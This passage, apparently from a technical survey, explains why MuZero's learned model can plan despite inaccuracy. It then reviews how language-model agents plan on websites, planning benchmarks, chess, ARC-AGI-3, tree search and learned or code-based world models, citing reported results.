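He et al. speculate that MuZero may owe its success less to planning than to the way the model improves the network. To predict values and policies several steps ahead, the network has to run the dynamics function repeatedly, which could give it a better internal representation of the game than a network that predicts only one step would have. In that case, the model would be useful even if the search found few improvements.

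In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, the one-step variant differed from the others in both its use of search and its training. Its model was trained to predict only one step ahead, while every other variant's was trained to predict five. The richer training could therefore explain part of the rise in the median from 46.7% to about 67% when search was used only for targets or only for data. It could not explain the further rise to 90.3%, because the variants involved were all trained on five steps and differed only in how they used search.

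To make the model represent more, Hamrick and colleagues also trained it to reconstruct observations. The agents usually began to improve sooner, but their final scores changed little except in Acrobot. There, the variant that used search only for training targets began to earn rewards, whereas it had learned nothing without this added training. This suggests that MuZero's usual training can leave out something the search needs.

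The Go results are harder to attribute to a better representation. After training, the network's representation of the current position is fixed, but MuZero's play kept improving with longer searches. The extra simulations could help only if the model's predictions distinguished good continuations from bad ones.

The Go searches also went beyond the moves that the policy network preferred most. MuZero shares AlphaZero's selection rule, under which longer searches try moves with lower priors. If another move has an average value of 0.5, the prior that an untried move needs to be selected falls from about 1.4% after 800 simulations to about 0.06% after 80,000. Most simulations would still follow likely moves, but the model had to handle many unlikely ones without misleading the search.

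He et al. did not test a board game, so their results don't contradict the Go results. This leaves open why the learned model is so much more useful in Go.

### Why an inaccurate model can still work

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* compared board games and Atari games directly. It trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and added a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen, to show what the model predicted.

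In the board games, the decoded pictures stayed accurate for several imagined moves and became blurred by about 20. Even when the model ran for a whole game, its predictions stayed close to the real game. In the Atari games, the predictions followed the real game for five steps, the number used in training, and then drifted away from it. The decoder reproduced small moving objects worst. It blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman, and it left out the ball in Breakout even when working from the current screen.

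The hidden state may contain an object that is missing from the decoded picture. The Breakout agent averaged 359 points, compared with about 30 for the human tester in the MuZero paper, and it could hardly have scored that high without some information about the ball. The decoder may have failed to extract that information because the ball covers very little of the screen.

Even in Go, the model's value estimates became less accurate further ahead. But tree search averages estimates, and the errors in Go went in both directions, so they can partly cancel. For example, if a line is truly worth 0.6 and the model's estimates along it are 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the estimates are off by 0.2 on average, but their mean is 0.6. A search that kept the highest estimate, as Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search did, would value the line at 0.9.

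In the paper's measurements, averages over 15 or 30 steps in Go were much more accurate than single estimates. In Gomoku, the errors stopped growing after a while. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the estimates were consistently too high or too low, but the error stayed within limits. A consistent error does little harm if it affects every action equally, since the best action still has the highest value.

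The paper also gives a more formal argument. If $\mu_i$ is the true value of action $i$, the average of the search's estimates is

$$\bar{X}_i = \mu_i + \Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the average error. The classic proof that tree search eventually finds the best action still holds if $\Delta_i$ shrinks to zero as the search continues. The paper bases this condition on its measurements and does not prove it, and a model whose errors all favoured the same bad action would violate it.

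MuZero's search has no test for the end of the game, but it similarly tolerates planning past that point. In Gomoku, the model's value estimates stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves after a player had won, so a search that continued past the end usually kept the right result.

Finally, the paper repeated the test of longer searches. More simulations made MuZero stronger in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. Performance fell in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once searches reached thousands of simulations. The paper's networks were much smaller than DeepMind's and trained with 16 or 18 simulations a move, so the contrast between board games and Atari doesn't depend on DeepMind's scale of training.

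The paper attributes the contrast partly to what the model must predict. A move in Go changes a few points on a small grid, while an action in Breakout or Ms. Pacman is followed by a new screen full of moving objects. Long lookahead is also more useful in Go, so an equally accurate model could help more there. The learned model therefore serves as a simulator in Go. In Breakout, search without the value network could not improve on the policy network, so He and colleagues' explanation remains plausible there.

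## How language-model agents plan without a reliable simulator

MuZero starts without a simulator but plays an enormous number of practice games. A language-model agent that changes a flight on an airline's website usually has neither a simulator of the site nor a chance to practise there. It has to rely on what its language model learned in training about websites, airlines and passengers.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe such an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompts, runs the tools and feeds the results back to the model. The model itself produces only text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions.

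### The loop, step by step

Suppose an airline has cancelled a Friday flight from Lisbon to Boston, and the passenger asks an agent for a Saturday flight that lands before 6 p.m. and costs at most €150 extra. The agent might proceed like this:

| Step | What the page shows | What the model writes | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cancelled booking and a "Change flight" button | The button should lead to other flights | Clicks the button |
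| 2 | Flights landing at 12:40 for €90 extra and at 17:10 for €40 extra | Both meet the goal, and the later one is cheaper | Selects the later flight |
| 3 | A message that the later flight has sold out | The earlier flight still meets the goal | Selects the earlier flight |
| 4 | A payment page with a total of €115, including a seat fee | The total is within the limit | Clicks "Pay" |
| 5 | A confirmation | The passenger has a suitable flight | Reports back and stops |

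Each row is one pass through the loop. The harness gives the model the goal, a record of the earlier steps and the latest observation. The model writes some reasoning and requests a tool call. The harness runs the call, and the result becomes the next observation. At step 3 the result contradicts the model's expectation, so the model revises its plan.

The plan exists only as text the model has written, and nothing makes the model compare several options before it acts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call many of these agents "largely reactive" because they go from the current observation to the next action without an explicit model of how the environment will change. The written reasoning can still include lookahead. At step 2, for example, the model could have written that a flight landing at 17:10 leaves only 50 minutes for delays. But the agent would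 have no way to check that prediction without acting.

### The four services on a live website

AlphaZero's simulator returns the exact position after any move, but an agent using the airline's site has to guess what a click will do until it clicks. A model that has read about many booking sites can often guess well, but the sold-out flight and the seat fee depended on data that the earlier pages didn't show. Li and colleagues add that predictions of states made of text may depend on background knowledge, and that there is rarely a single correct answer to check them against.

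The list of actions is open too. The harness may offer only a few tools, such as clicking and typing, but the agent can type anything and visit any site, so it has to come up with its own candidate actions. A flight to Providence, about an hour from Boston by road, might suit the passenger better than either option on the page, but if the agent never proposes it, it has no more chance of being chosen than a chess move with a prior of zero. Nothing filters out impossible actions in advance, so the site rejects them only after the agent has tried them.

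No function scores the result, so at step 5 the agent decides that it has finished, and the passenger may disagree. The confirmation proves that a booking exists, but the passenger might have preferred to pay another €30 to sit next to a travelling companion. The request didn't mention seats, so the model has to fill in part of the goal as well as pursue it.

The agent can't copy or reset the site either. The Back button reopens an earlier page but doesn't restore the site's earlier state, since other customers may have bought seats in the meantime. The agent can abandon its selections until step 4, when it spends the passenger's money. It can't test the payment on a copy of the site first to see whether another charge will appear.

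### Acting and replanning instead of looking ahead

AlphaZero searches before each move, whereas the website agent acts, observes the result and plans again. Acting in the real environment always reveals an action's true effect, but the agent can try only one action at a time and must continue from the resulting state. This worked well when the cheaper flight sold out, because the agent wasted only one click on its mistaken prediction.

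The method depends on mistakes that the agent can notice and undo. Suppose a task needs 20 correct actions, and the agent gets each one wrong 5% of the time. If it notices every mistake and can undo it with one extra action, it needs about 22 actions on average to finish. If a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of success is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

A simulator that caught four out of five mistakes before the agent made them would cut the error rate to 1% and raise the chance of success to about 82%. In the version where mistakes can be undone, the same simulator would save fewer than two actions.

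Irreversible steps seem to be rare, making up 0.8% of tool calls according to the Anthropic figure mentioned earlier. But if they were spread randomly across tasks, about a third of tasks with 50 calls would include at least one. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as making purchases.

Without a simulator, an agent can still prepare for an irreversible step such as paying for a ticket. It can read the fare conditions first, or choose a refundable ticket so that the payment can be reversed. It can also ask the passenger to confirm the purchase, relying on the passenger to anticipate the consequences.

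### Why coding agents are a partial exception

An agent that repairs the airline's fare calculator is better off because it can work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the program and its files. It can run the changed program to see exactly what it does, and restore the old files if the change fails. Automated tests check whether the program gives the right fares in particular cases. The sandbox supplies next states and resets, and the tests supply part of the score, but there is still no fixed list of possible edits. Li and colleagues similarly note that running code can replace predictions in words where an environment has precise rules of execution.

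This sandbox is a simulator, but it is exact only for the software it contains. If the fare calculator calls another company's payment service, the sandbox needs a stand-in that may behave differently. The tests cover only the cases their author thought of, so an agent can pass all of them and some passengers' fares can still be wrong.

An agent with a sandbox may still work much as it would on a website, making one edit after another and correcting errors as they appear. It may never run a search like AlphaZero's, which would compare several edits from the same starting point.

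### Planning from complete written rules

Some experiments give a language model written rules that are complete enough to build an exact simulator of the environment, but no program that runs them. The model itself has to work out each next state, check that each action is legal and recognise the goal.

Researchers usually write these rules in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before a planner can use it, and effects, which describe what it changes. For instance, driving a truck from Paris to London requires the truck to be in Paris and a road to connect the cities, and its effect is to put the truck in London. A task adds the objects, the starting situation and the goal. The experimenters run the model's submitted plan through a checking program, so they have an exact simulator, but the model cannot query it.

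*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) tested language models on a set of planning tasks and found that they did poorly at generating plans, even though the tasks were small. In Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, the tasks had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder tasks, with up to 477 blocks. They created 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, and gave each model one attempt at each task, without tools. For comparison, they ran classical planners, which search through states computed exactly from the rules. The table compares two language models with Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of these planners. The last column gives Gemini's results after the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string.

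| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner (collecting tools, tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (painting a pattern) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
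| Rovers (coordinating planetary vehicles) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than a planning program that had an exact simulator and 30 minutes for each task. The older GPT-3.5 solved none, and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Language models therefore no longer need a supplied simulator to produce long, valid plans, at least when the rules are complete and the model can read them. Planning programs still use far less computing power. They typically solved tasks within seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models need clusters of graphics processors.

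Memory of familiar puzzles explains only part of this result. Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, even under random names. It never identified the other four domains, yet it lost only seven tasks in them.

But a long plan does not always require much lookahead. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that, in Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch. This procedure always works, so the model only has to keep track of where the blocks are and doesn't have to compare alternatives. The language models did best in domains with repetitive action patterns. They did much worse than Scorpion Maidu in Rovers and in Sokoban, where mistakes can be irreversible.

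Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, examined whether the plans were also efficient. In their main Blocksworld tasks, the planner has to dig several goal blocks out of separate towers and stack them. Moving a covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block after the first. The shortest plan therefore has

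$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b} 2 \cdot \text{depth}(b) + 2(n-1)$$

actions, where $n$ is the number of goal blocks and $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of block $b$. Three goal blocks under one, three and two other blocks need 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro produced plans of about this length for more than 100 goal blocks, while the classical planner LAMA had difficulty at around 25. Bohnet and colleagues report that Gemini solved about 58% of these tasks but only 21% with a plan of the minimum length, so many of its valid plans must have been somewhat too long, although they describe the plans as optimal. When they put two goal blocks in each tower, Gemini solved about as many tasks, but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

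As the tasks grew, Gemini's plans went abruptly from good to invalid. Bohnet and colleagues found evidence in its reasoning that it simulates the moves one at a time in text. That would explain the abrupt failures, because after one mistake about where a block is, every later step starts from the wrong state. It would also make the written reasoning a rough substitute for some of what a simulator does. The model can describe a move's result, reject it and return to the earlier position without moving a real block, though no program checks whether the description was right.

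### The same rules, one action at a time

A model that writes out a whole plan can revise it before submitting it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) examines what happens when each action takes effect immediately. It uses 50 planning tasks described in ordinary language, 40 of them solvable. In the offline version, the model returned a complete plan. In the online version, it acted through tools and could check the current state at any time, but any illegal action ended the attempt.

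All four models did worse online than offline, although the online version should be no harder, since an agent can work out the whole plan first and then carry it out. GPT-4o did best, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks offline and 40% online.

An illegal step also ruined an offline plan, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gap. The researchers suspect that the agents committed to actions before they had a complete plan, based on beliefs they rarely checked. Agents took an average of 5.8 actions per attempt but checked the current state only 0.5 times, even though the instructions advised checking when unsure. Illegal actions ended about two-thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks.

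Asking the same model to review each action before it was taken did not help. Illegal actions ended 66% of attempts with the reviewer and 67% without it, and the reviewer's objections used up so many steps that 15% of attempts ran out of time. The reviewer could not look at the state or run the rules, whereas a simulator would have computed whether each action was legal.

The agents also rarely noticed when a task was impossible, reaching the right conclusion in only 32 of 360 attempts at such tasks across both versions. A program with exact rules can prove that no plan exists by trying every reachable state, if there aren't too many. A language model has no such procedure unless it carries one out in its reasoning. An agent with this weakness would keep trying to rebook the passenger when no flight fits the request.

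The experiment used models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 generations, which had no special training in long reasoning, so newer models may do considerably better. Each configuration attempted each task only once. All the tasks had fixed rules and fully visible states, which made them easier to plan for than a live website.

### Chess without the rule code

Language models can be compared with AlphaZero at chess. A language model has learned the rules from its training text but has no program that computes the position after a move.

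*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) gave models tools to view the board, list the legal moves and make a move. The game code decided when the game was over. The models therefore had access to the legal moves in the real position and to whether the game had ended there, as MuZero does, but they could not try a move on a copy of the board. Their opponent played random moves.

Among the 44 models compared, those without special training in reasoning won an average of 0.7% of their games. In 71.9% of games, they lost for reasons unrelated to lookahead, by repeatedly giving invalid commands or running out of turns without making a move. Reasoning models won 45.4% on average, and OpenAI's o3, with a medium amount of reasoning, won all 30 of its games.

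Kolasani and colleagues then had the better models play a chess engine with adjustable strength. With a low amount of reasoning, o3 reached a rating of about 758, slightly above the average player on Chess.com. The AlphaZero ratings given earlier come from a different pool of players, so they aren't directly comparable, but AlphaZero's policy network is clearly far stronger, even without search.

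To see how much the list of legal moves mattered, the researchers changed what two models received. Each score is the share of available points over 30 games against the random opponent:

| What the model received | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for the board and the legal moves | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| No way to get the legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Board and legal moves in every prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |

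Grok 3 Mini did much worse without the list. The apparent improvement in o4-mini could be chance, given only 30 games. Both models did best when they received all the information at once and only had to name a move, so part of their weakness was in using the tools. o4-mini's score also rose to 95% when it received the position in a standard one-line notation instead of a diagram.

*ChessArena* (2025) measured how often models make illegal moves with and without a list of legal moves. The reasoning model Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking made illegal moves in 0.3% of its replies with the list and 8.7% without it. If these errors were independent, the model would get through 40 moves without an illegal one 89% of the time with the list and 3% of the time without it. For Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model trained for chess, the rate rose from 0.2% with the list to 30.7% without it. The much stronger o3 made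 illegal moves in only 1.6% of its replies without the list, although 51.1% of its replies in the same test were in the wrong format.

Doubao chose top moves 51.4% of the time both with and without the list of legal moves. Legal actions are the easiest simulator output to replace, since a strong model mostly knows which moves are legal. Choosing among them requires predicting and judging what follows, and LLM CHESS gave the models no help with that. More reasoning improved scores against the random opponent by up to 20 percentage points, which suggests that the models can do some of this prediction and judgment in text. Combining suggestions from three or five parallel runs of o4-mini made little difference in games against the engine.

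These results don't isolate the effect of the missing simulator, because AlphaZero's network also learned from games played with search. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did surprisingly well without such training, but it had the full record of each game, whereas LLM CHESS provides only the current position. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so these ratings probably understate what current models can do.

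### Games without instructions

The model knows the rules in chess and in the planning tasks, but not in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that an agent has to explore unfamiliar games, infer their rules and goals, and plan its actions without instructions. It must find out what its actions do by taking them.

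The best score on ARC Prize's standard harness was 0.50% in March 2026 and 30.16% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own method for managing the model's context, meaning the text and other information available to it at each step.

Neither harness includes a simulator of the games. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep between actions, while OpenAI's also preserves its hidden reasoning. An agent that forgets what it learned about a game has to rediscover it or plan from wrong assumptions. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it kept its earlier reasoning and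 compressed its context. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. Astra had little new reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the fuller record of past actions and observations probably accounts for much of the gain. TNW also warns against the common comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

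The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% shows that an agent can learn to act effectively in an unfamiliar game without receiving its rules or a simulator. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize, so trial and error alone is unlikely to explain its performance. To be that efficient, it must have predicted the effects of many actions before taking them. Other entrants have had their agents write a simulator of each game. One such system, Tycho, scored 100% on the public demonstration games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists results that the foundation has not verified.

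ARC-AGI-3 tells us less about irreversible actions, because a wrong move in a puzzle game has no consequences outside the game. ARC Prize (2026), reporting on a competition on these games, describes an agent with an optional prompt that made it choose safe or reversible moves when it was unsure. The agent's best run had this and several other options turned off, so the result doesn't show whether caution lowered the score. There would be more reason to use the prompt if the agent were buying flights with someone else's money.

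## What happens when language-model agents are given a simulator

If planning gets most of its strength from the simulator, an agent without one should improve when researchers add one. Researchers can test this on web tasks and games because they can copy the environment or write down its rules. They have also asked language models to predict the result of each action, which requires neither a copy nor complete rules.

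### Searching on a resettable website

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), Koh, McAleer and colleagues let a web agent try several courses of action before choosing one. They tested it on two benchmarks, WebArena (812 tasks) and VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also involve images). Both use working imitations of popular websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum, which researchers host on their own machines. One task is to find the cheapest red Toyota under $2,000. A program checks whether the agent succeeded.

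The search keeps a list of states of the website that it could explore, ordered by score, and repeats these steps:

1. It restores the highest-scored state on the list.
2. GPT-4o judges how close this state is to the goal.
3. The agent's language model suggests a next action 20 times, and the search keeps the five most frequent suggestions.
4. The search tries these actions on the website and adds the resulting states to the list.

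After 20 states, or earlier if one scores high enough, the agent goes to the best state found.

To score a state, GPT-4o reads the task, the screenshots and the earlier actions, then gives one of three ratings: the agent has succeeded (1 point), has not succeeded but is on the right track (0.5), or has failed (0). The state's score is the average of 20 such ratings. Four ratings of 1, ten of 0.5 and six of 0 would give a score of 0.45. Language models therefore replace AlphaZero's policy and value network, and the website replaces the rules of the game.

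| Agent | Benchmark | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | VisualWebArena | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | WebArena | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | VisualWebArena | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | WebArena | 7.6% | 10.1% |

All these agents could take at most five actions per task. GPT-4o without search completed only 19.8% of VisualWebArena tasks even when allowed 30 actions, so search helped more than a higher action limit did.

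The search also did better than repeated attempts. On a subset of 200 tasks, GPT-4o solved 24.5% without search. Letting it make several complete attempts and keeping the one with the highest score raised this to about 30%, where it levelled off. A search of five states, which used about as much computing as five complete attempts, solved 32.0%, and the full search solved 37.0%.

The success rate depended heavily on the judge. With one answer from the judge per state instead of 20, the full search solved 28.5% of the subset. When Koh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's judgments with the benchmark's own checking program, the search solved 43.5%. Even with correct next states and a correct test of success, the agent failed on more than half the tasks. Some tasks need more than five actions, and the search can't find a solution that depends on an action the language model never generates. The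 checking program also doesn't measure partial progress, so it can't guide the search until some branch reaches the goal.

### Why this search fails on live sites

Koh and colleagues restore an earlier state by resetting the whole website and repeating the actions that led there, because the browser's Back button can lose text that the agent has typed. Returning to a state four clicks deep therefore takes a reset and four more clicks. Search can also multiply the number of language-model calls per decision by up to 20.

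This works because the researchers control the website, and the same actions always lead to the same state. Neither is true of the airline's site, where the search would also have to make a real payment to find out what happens after clicking "Pay". Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to block such actions, but then the search can't explore what follows them, and these are the actions for which lookahead would be most useful.

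Later agents improved on these results both with and without tree search. *WebOperator* (2025) combined tree search with safer backtracking and solved 54.6% of WebArena tasks, also with GPT-4o and a budget of 20 steps. The best earlier tree search in its comparison solved 37.2%. Both used the same language model and websites, so the difference must come from the design of the agent and its search. But in Koh and colleagues' own comparison, AgentOccam-Judge solved 45.7% of WebArena tasks without tree search, more than twice as many as their searching agent. On VisualWebArena, *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) outperformed Koh and colleagues' tree search with much less computation by reusing experience from earlier tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these success rates are weak evidence about current agents.

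### Predicting outcomes with a language model

An agent that can't undo a click could predict its result first. WebDreamer and the WMA web agent were early systems that did this with a language model. According to Li and colleagues, WebDreamer prompts an existing language model to act as the simulator, whereas WMA trains one on recorded transitions. The model might predict, for example, that selecting the 17:10 flight will add €40 to the total and open the payment page. The agent can compare such predictions for several actions before it clicks.

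A web page can run to thousands of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, but a click usually changes only a few elements. WMA's model therefore learns to describe only the change. In WebDreamer's experiments, descriptions of changes worked about as well as complete pages for choosing the next action, but their quality fell faster than that of complete pages when the agent planned further ahead.

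Trained models can predict a single step very accurately when the environment is simple. Li and colleagues report single-step accuracy of about 99% in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and SciWorld, a text game about science experiments. Errors still compound, as they do in MuZero's model. If they were independent, only about 82% of 20-step predictions would be error-free. R-WoM, a 2025 study of language models as simulators of computer tasks, found that the models predicted the next state well but that their performance fell rapidly over full procedures.

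More recent systems use far more data. WebWorld uses 1.06 million sequences of real web interactions, compared with 40,000 to 70,000 per environment for the text-game results. The Qwen Team (2026) trained the language models in *Qwen-AgentWorld* on more than 10 million sequences from seven kinds of environment, including web browsers, command-line terminals, Android phones and software projects. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model predicts the complete error message that appears when the computer runs out of memory.

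To measure world models' accuracy, the Qwen Team recorded five frontier models working on nine agent benchmarks. The team gives a world model the history and the next action, and a judge compares the predicted observation with the recorded one on five criteria. The team reports that its model does better than existing frontier models. These scores aren't comparable with the 99% for text games, because a judge can give a prediction a good mark even if it differs from the real result in a detail that might matter, such as a ticket price.

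Training can't teach a model to predict facts it has no access to. The Qwen Team's prompts can supply such facts by describing the starting state in detail, including the installed software and the free disk space. One prompt specifies a machine with 2 GB of free space and tells the model to simulate a large installation that downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. An agent can look up the free space on its own machine, but it can't look up how many seats are left in an airline's database.

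The Qwen Team used its model mainly to train agents rather than to give them lookahead. It simulated about 4,000 environments for agents to practise in, and reports larger gains than from training in real environments alone. One reason is that it can make the simulator difficult on purpose, for instance by having a search tool return incomplete results, so that the agent learns to keep looking. This is evidence that an imperfect simulator can improve an agent's policy, but it doesn't show how much the agent would gain from consulting the simulator before each action.

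### Simulators written as code

A language model can also write a simulator as an ordinary program. The program computes each next state in the same way every time, so the language model no longer has to predict it. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions that such a program needs for a game, including most of those that AlphaZero gets from its rule code. If the program is correct, a tree search can use it without any training.

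*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) tested this on ten two-player games, including four invented for the study so that no existing code could help. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in ordinary language and records of five games played with random moves, then asked it for a program in the OpenSpiel library's format.

The records also help catch errors. Each recorded move becomes a set of tests that check whether the program runs without crashing and produces the same next state, legal actions and reward. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and revises the program. The procedure keeps several versions and mostly revises those that pass more tests, but it sometimes returns to one it has revised less often. It stops when a version passes every test, or after 500 revisions.

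Lehrach and colleagues then tested the finished programs on 10,000 new transitions. For the five games without hidden information, four programs made no errors, and the backgammon program was right 99.93% of the time. These five programs took between 2 and 17 calls to Gemini on average to produce.

The agent ran a tree search of 1,000 simulations per move on the generated program. Its main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the same rules and five game records and chose moves directly. Another opponent ran a tree search on the true rules. The table shows results per 100 games, listed separately for when the agent moved first and second. Any remaining games were draws.

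| Game | Wins against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Wins–losses against search on the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 8–92, 7–93 |
| Connect four | 100, 100 | 2, 1 | 69–31, 28–72 |
| Noughts and crosses | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | 0–0, 0–0 |
| Generalised noughts and crosses | 89, 93 | 0, 0 | 88–12, 37–63 |
| Generalised chess | 100, 100 | 92, 97 | 18–43, 49–17 |

A player forfeited by making an illegal move or failing to produce a valid one, and the players did not receive a list of legal moves. Most of the program's wins in generalised chess and all of its wins in backgammon therefore show only that it followed the rules more reliably than Gemini did. Connect four is better evidence that lookahead helps, because Gemini almost always played legally and still lost every game. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, found a similar result with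 OpenAI's models. Search on a generated connect-four program beat the same model choosing moves directly by 29 games to 1.

The agent gains both a simulator and a tree search in these experiments, so the results don't separate their effects. Lehrach and colleagues also used the generated programs to train a small network on 10 million steps of simulated play against a random opponent. The network then chose its moves without search. In connect four, the network lost all 200 games to the tree search, although both relied on the same program. Training against a stronger opponent might have narrowed the gap, but access to the simulator alone did not determine how well an agent played.

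### Hidden cards and rare rules

In games with hidden information, the agent also needs a function that works out which hidden cards are consistent with what it has seen, and Gemini wrote this too. In gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase, the simulator was too inaccurate to plan with. It predicted only 75% of new transitions correctly even after 500 revisions, and the agent forfeited 94% of its games against a search that used the true rules. The agent beat Gemini only because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of their games.

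Lehrach and colleagues describe their agent as about as good as a search on the true rules, but it lost 185 of 200 backgammon games when planning with a program that was 99.93% accurate. Part of the explanation may be that a search queries the program many times. It runs ten random playouts from each new position in the tree. If a playout lasted 50 moves, a search of 1,000 simulations would compute about 500,000 transitions, and at the measured error rate about 340 of them would be wrong. Whether these errors could cause so many losses depends on where they occur.

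Aguilar Martín measured how much one missing rule weakens a player in a small board game. The rule is a tiebreak that awards the win to the side with more material when the game reaches its length limit. It decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. A program without the rule could pass every test based on random games, and it was right about more than 98% of the states that the search visited. Yet across 4,800 games, a player using that program scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for a player with the complete rules.

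The danger of accepting such a program is the cost of the missing rule multiplied by the chance that the tests don't reveal it:

$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1 - \text{rarity})^N$$

Here rarity is the share of random games in which the rule comes up, and $N$ is the number of games in the tests. Missing the tiebreak lowered performance in play by 9.1 percentage points. The tiebreak comes up in 2.5% of random games, so the probability that it never comes up in five games, the number Lehrach and colleagues used, is $0.975^5 \approx 88\%$, and the expected loss is 8 points. With 100 games, the probability falls to about 8% and the expected loss to 0.7 points.

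In Aguilar Martín's experiments, the language models translated written rules into code correctly, but when the written rules left out the tiebreak, they never worked it out from examples, even ones chosen to show it. This contradicts the formula's assumption that a test which reveals a rule also gets it into the program. The problem did not occur in small games with complete written rules, because every program that passed the tests was also correct in the positions the search visited.

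Testing the program on skilled play is more effective than adding random games. To show this, Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon with a deliberately faulty function for inferring hidden information. The function passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but an agent using it lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with a game by a competent player exposed four errors. An earlier study, *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), measured accuracy by the share of recorded transitions that a program reproduces. Such a measure can miss an error that decides half of all serious games.

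### An exact simulator as an optional tool

In the experiments with websites and generated code, ordinary software ran the search and determined when to query the simulator. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide when to query a simulator. They tested nine models that can read images on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding an object in a three-dimensional home, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban.

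The simulator was a clone of the current environment, so its predictions were accurate. The agent could submit up to three actions and receive images of the results without changing the real environment. In one condition, the agent was not told about the simulator. In another, using it was optional, and in the last, the instructions required the agent to simulate before acting. The table gives average success rates over the four tasks and the share of attempts in which the agent used the simulator at least once when it was optional.

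| Model | No simulator | Optional | Attempts that used it | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 100% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% | 24% |
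| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% | 24% |

The optional simulator improved the average of only two models, by at most two points. Requiring its use made every model worse. The Qwen Team argues that an agent that can predict an action's result should, in principle, do at least as well as one that can't, because it could ignore unhelpful predictions, but these agents did not manage that.

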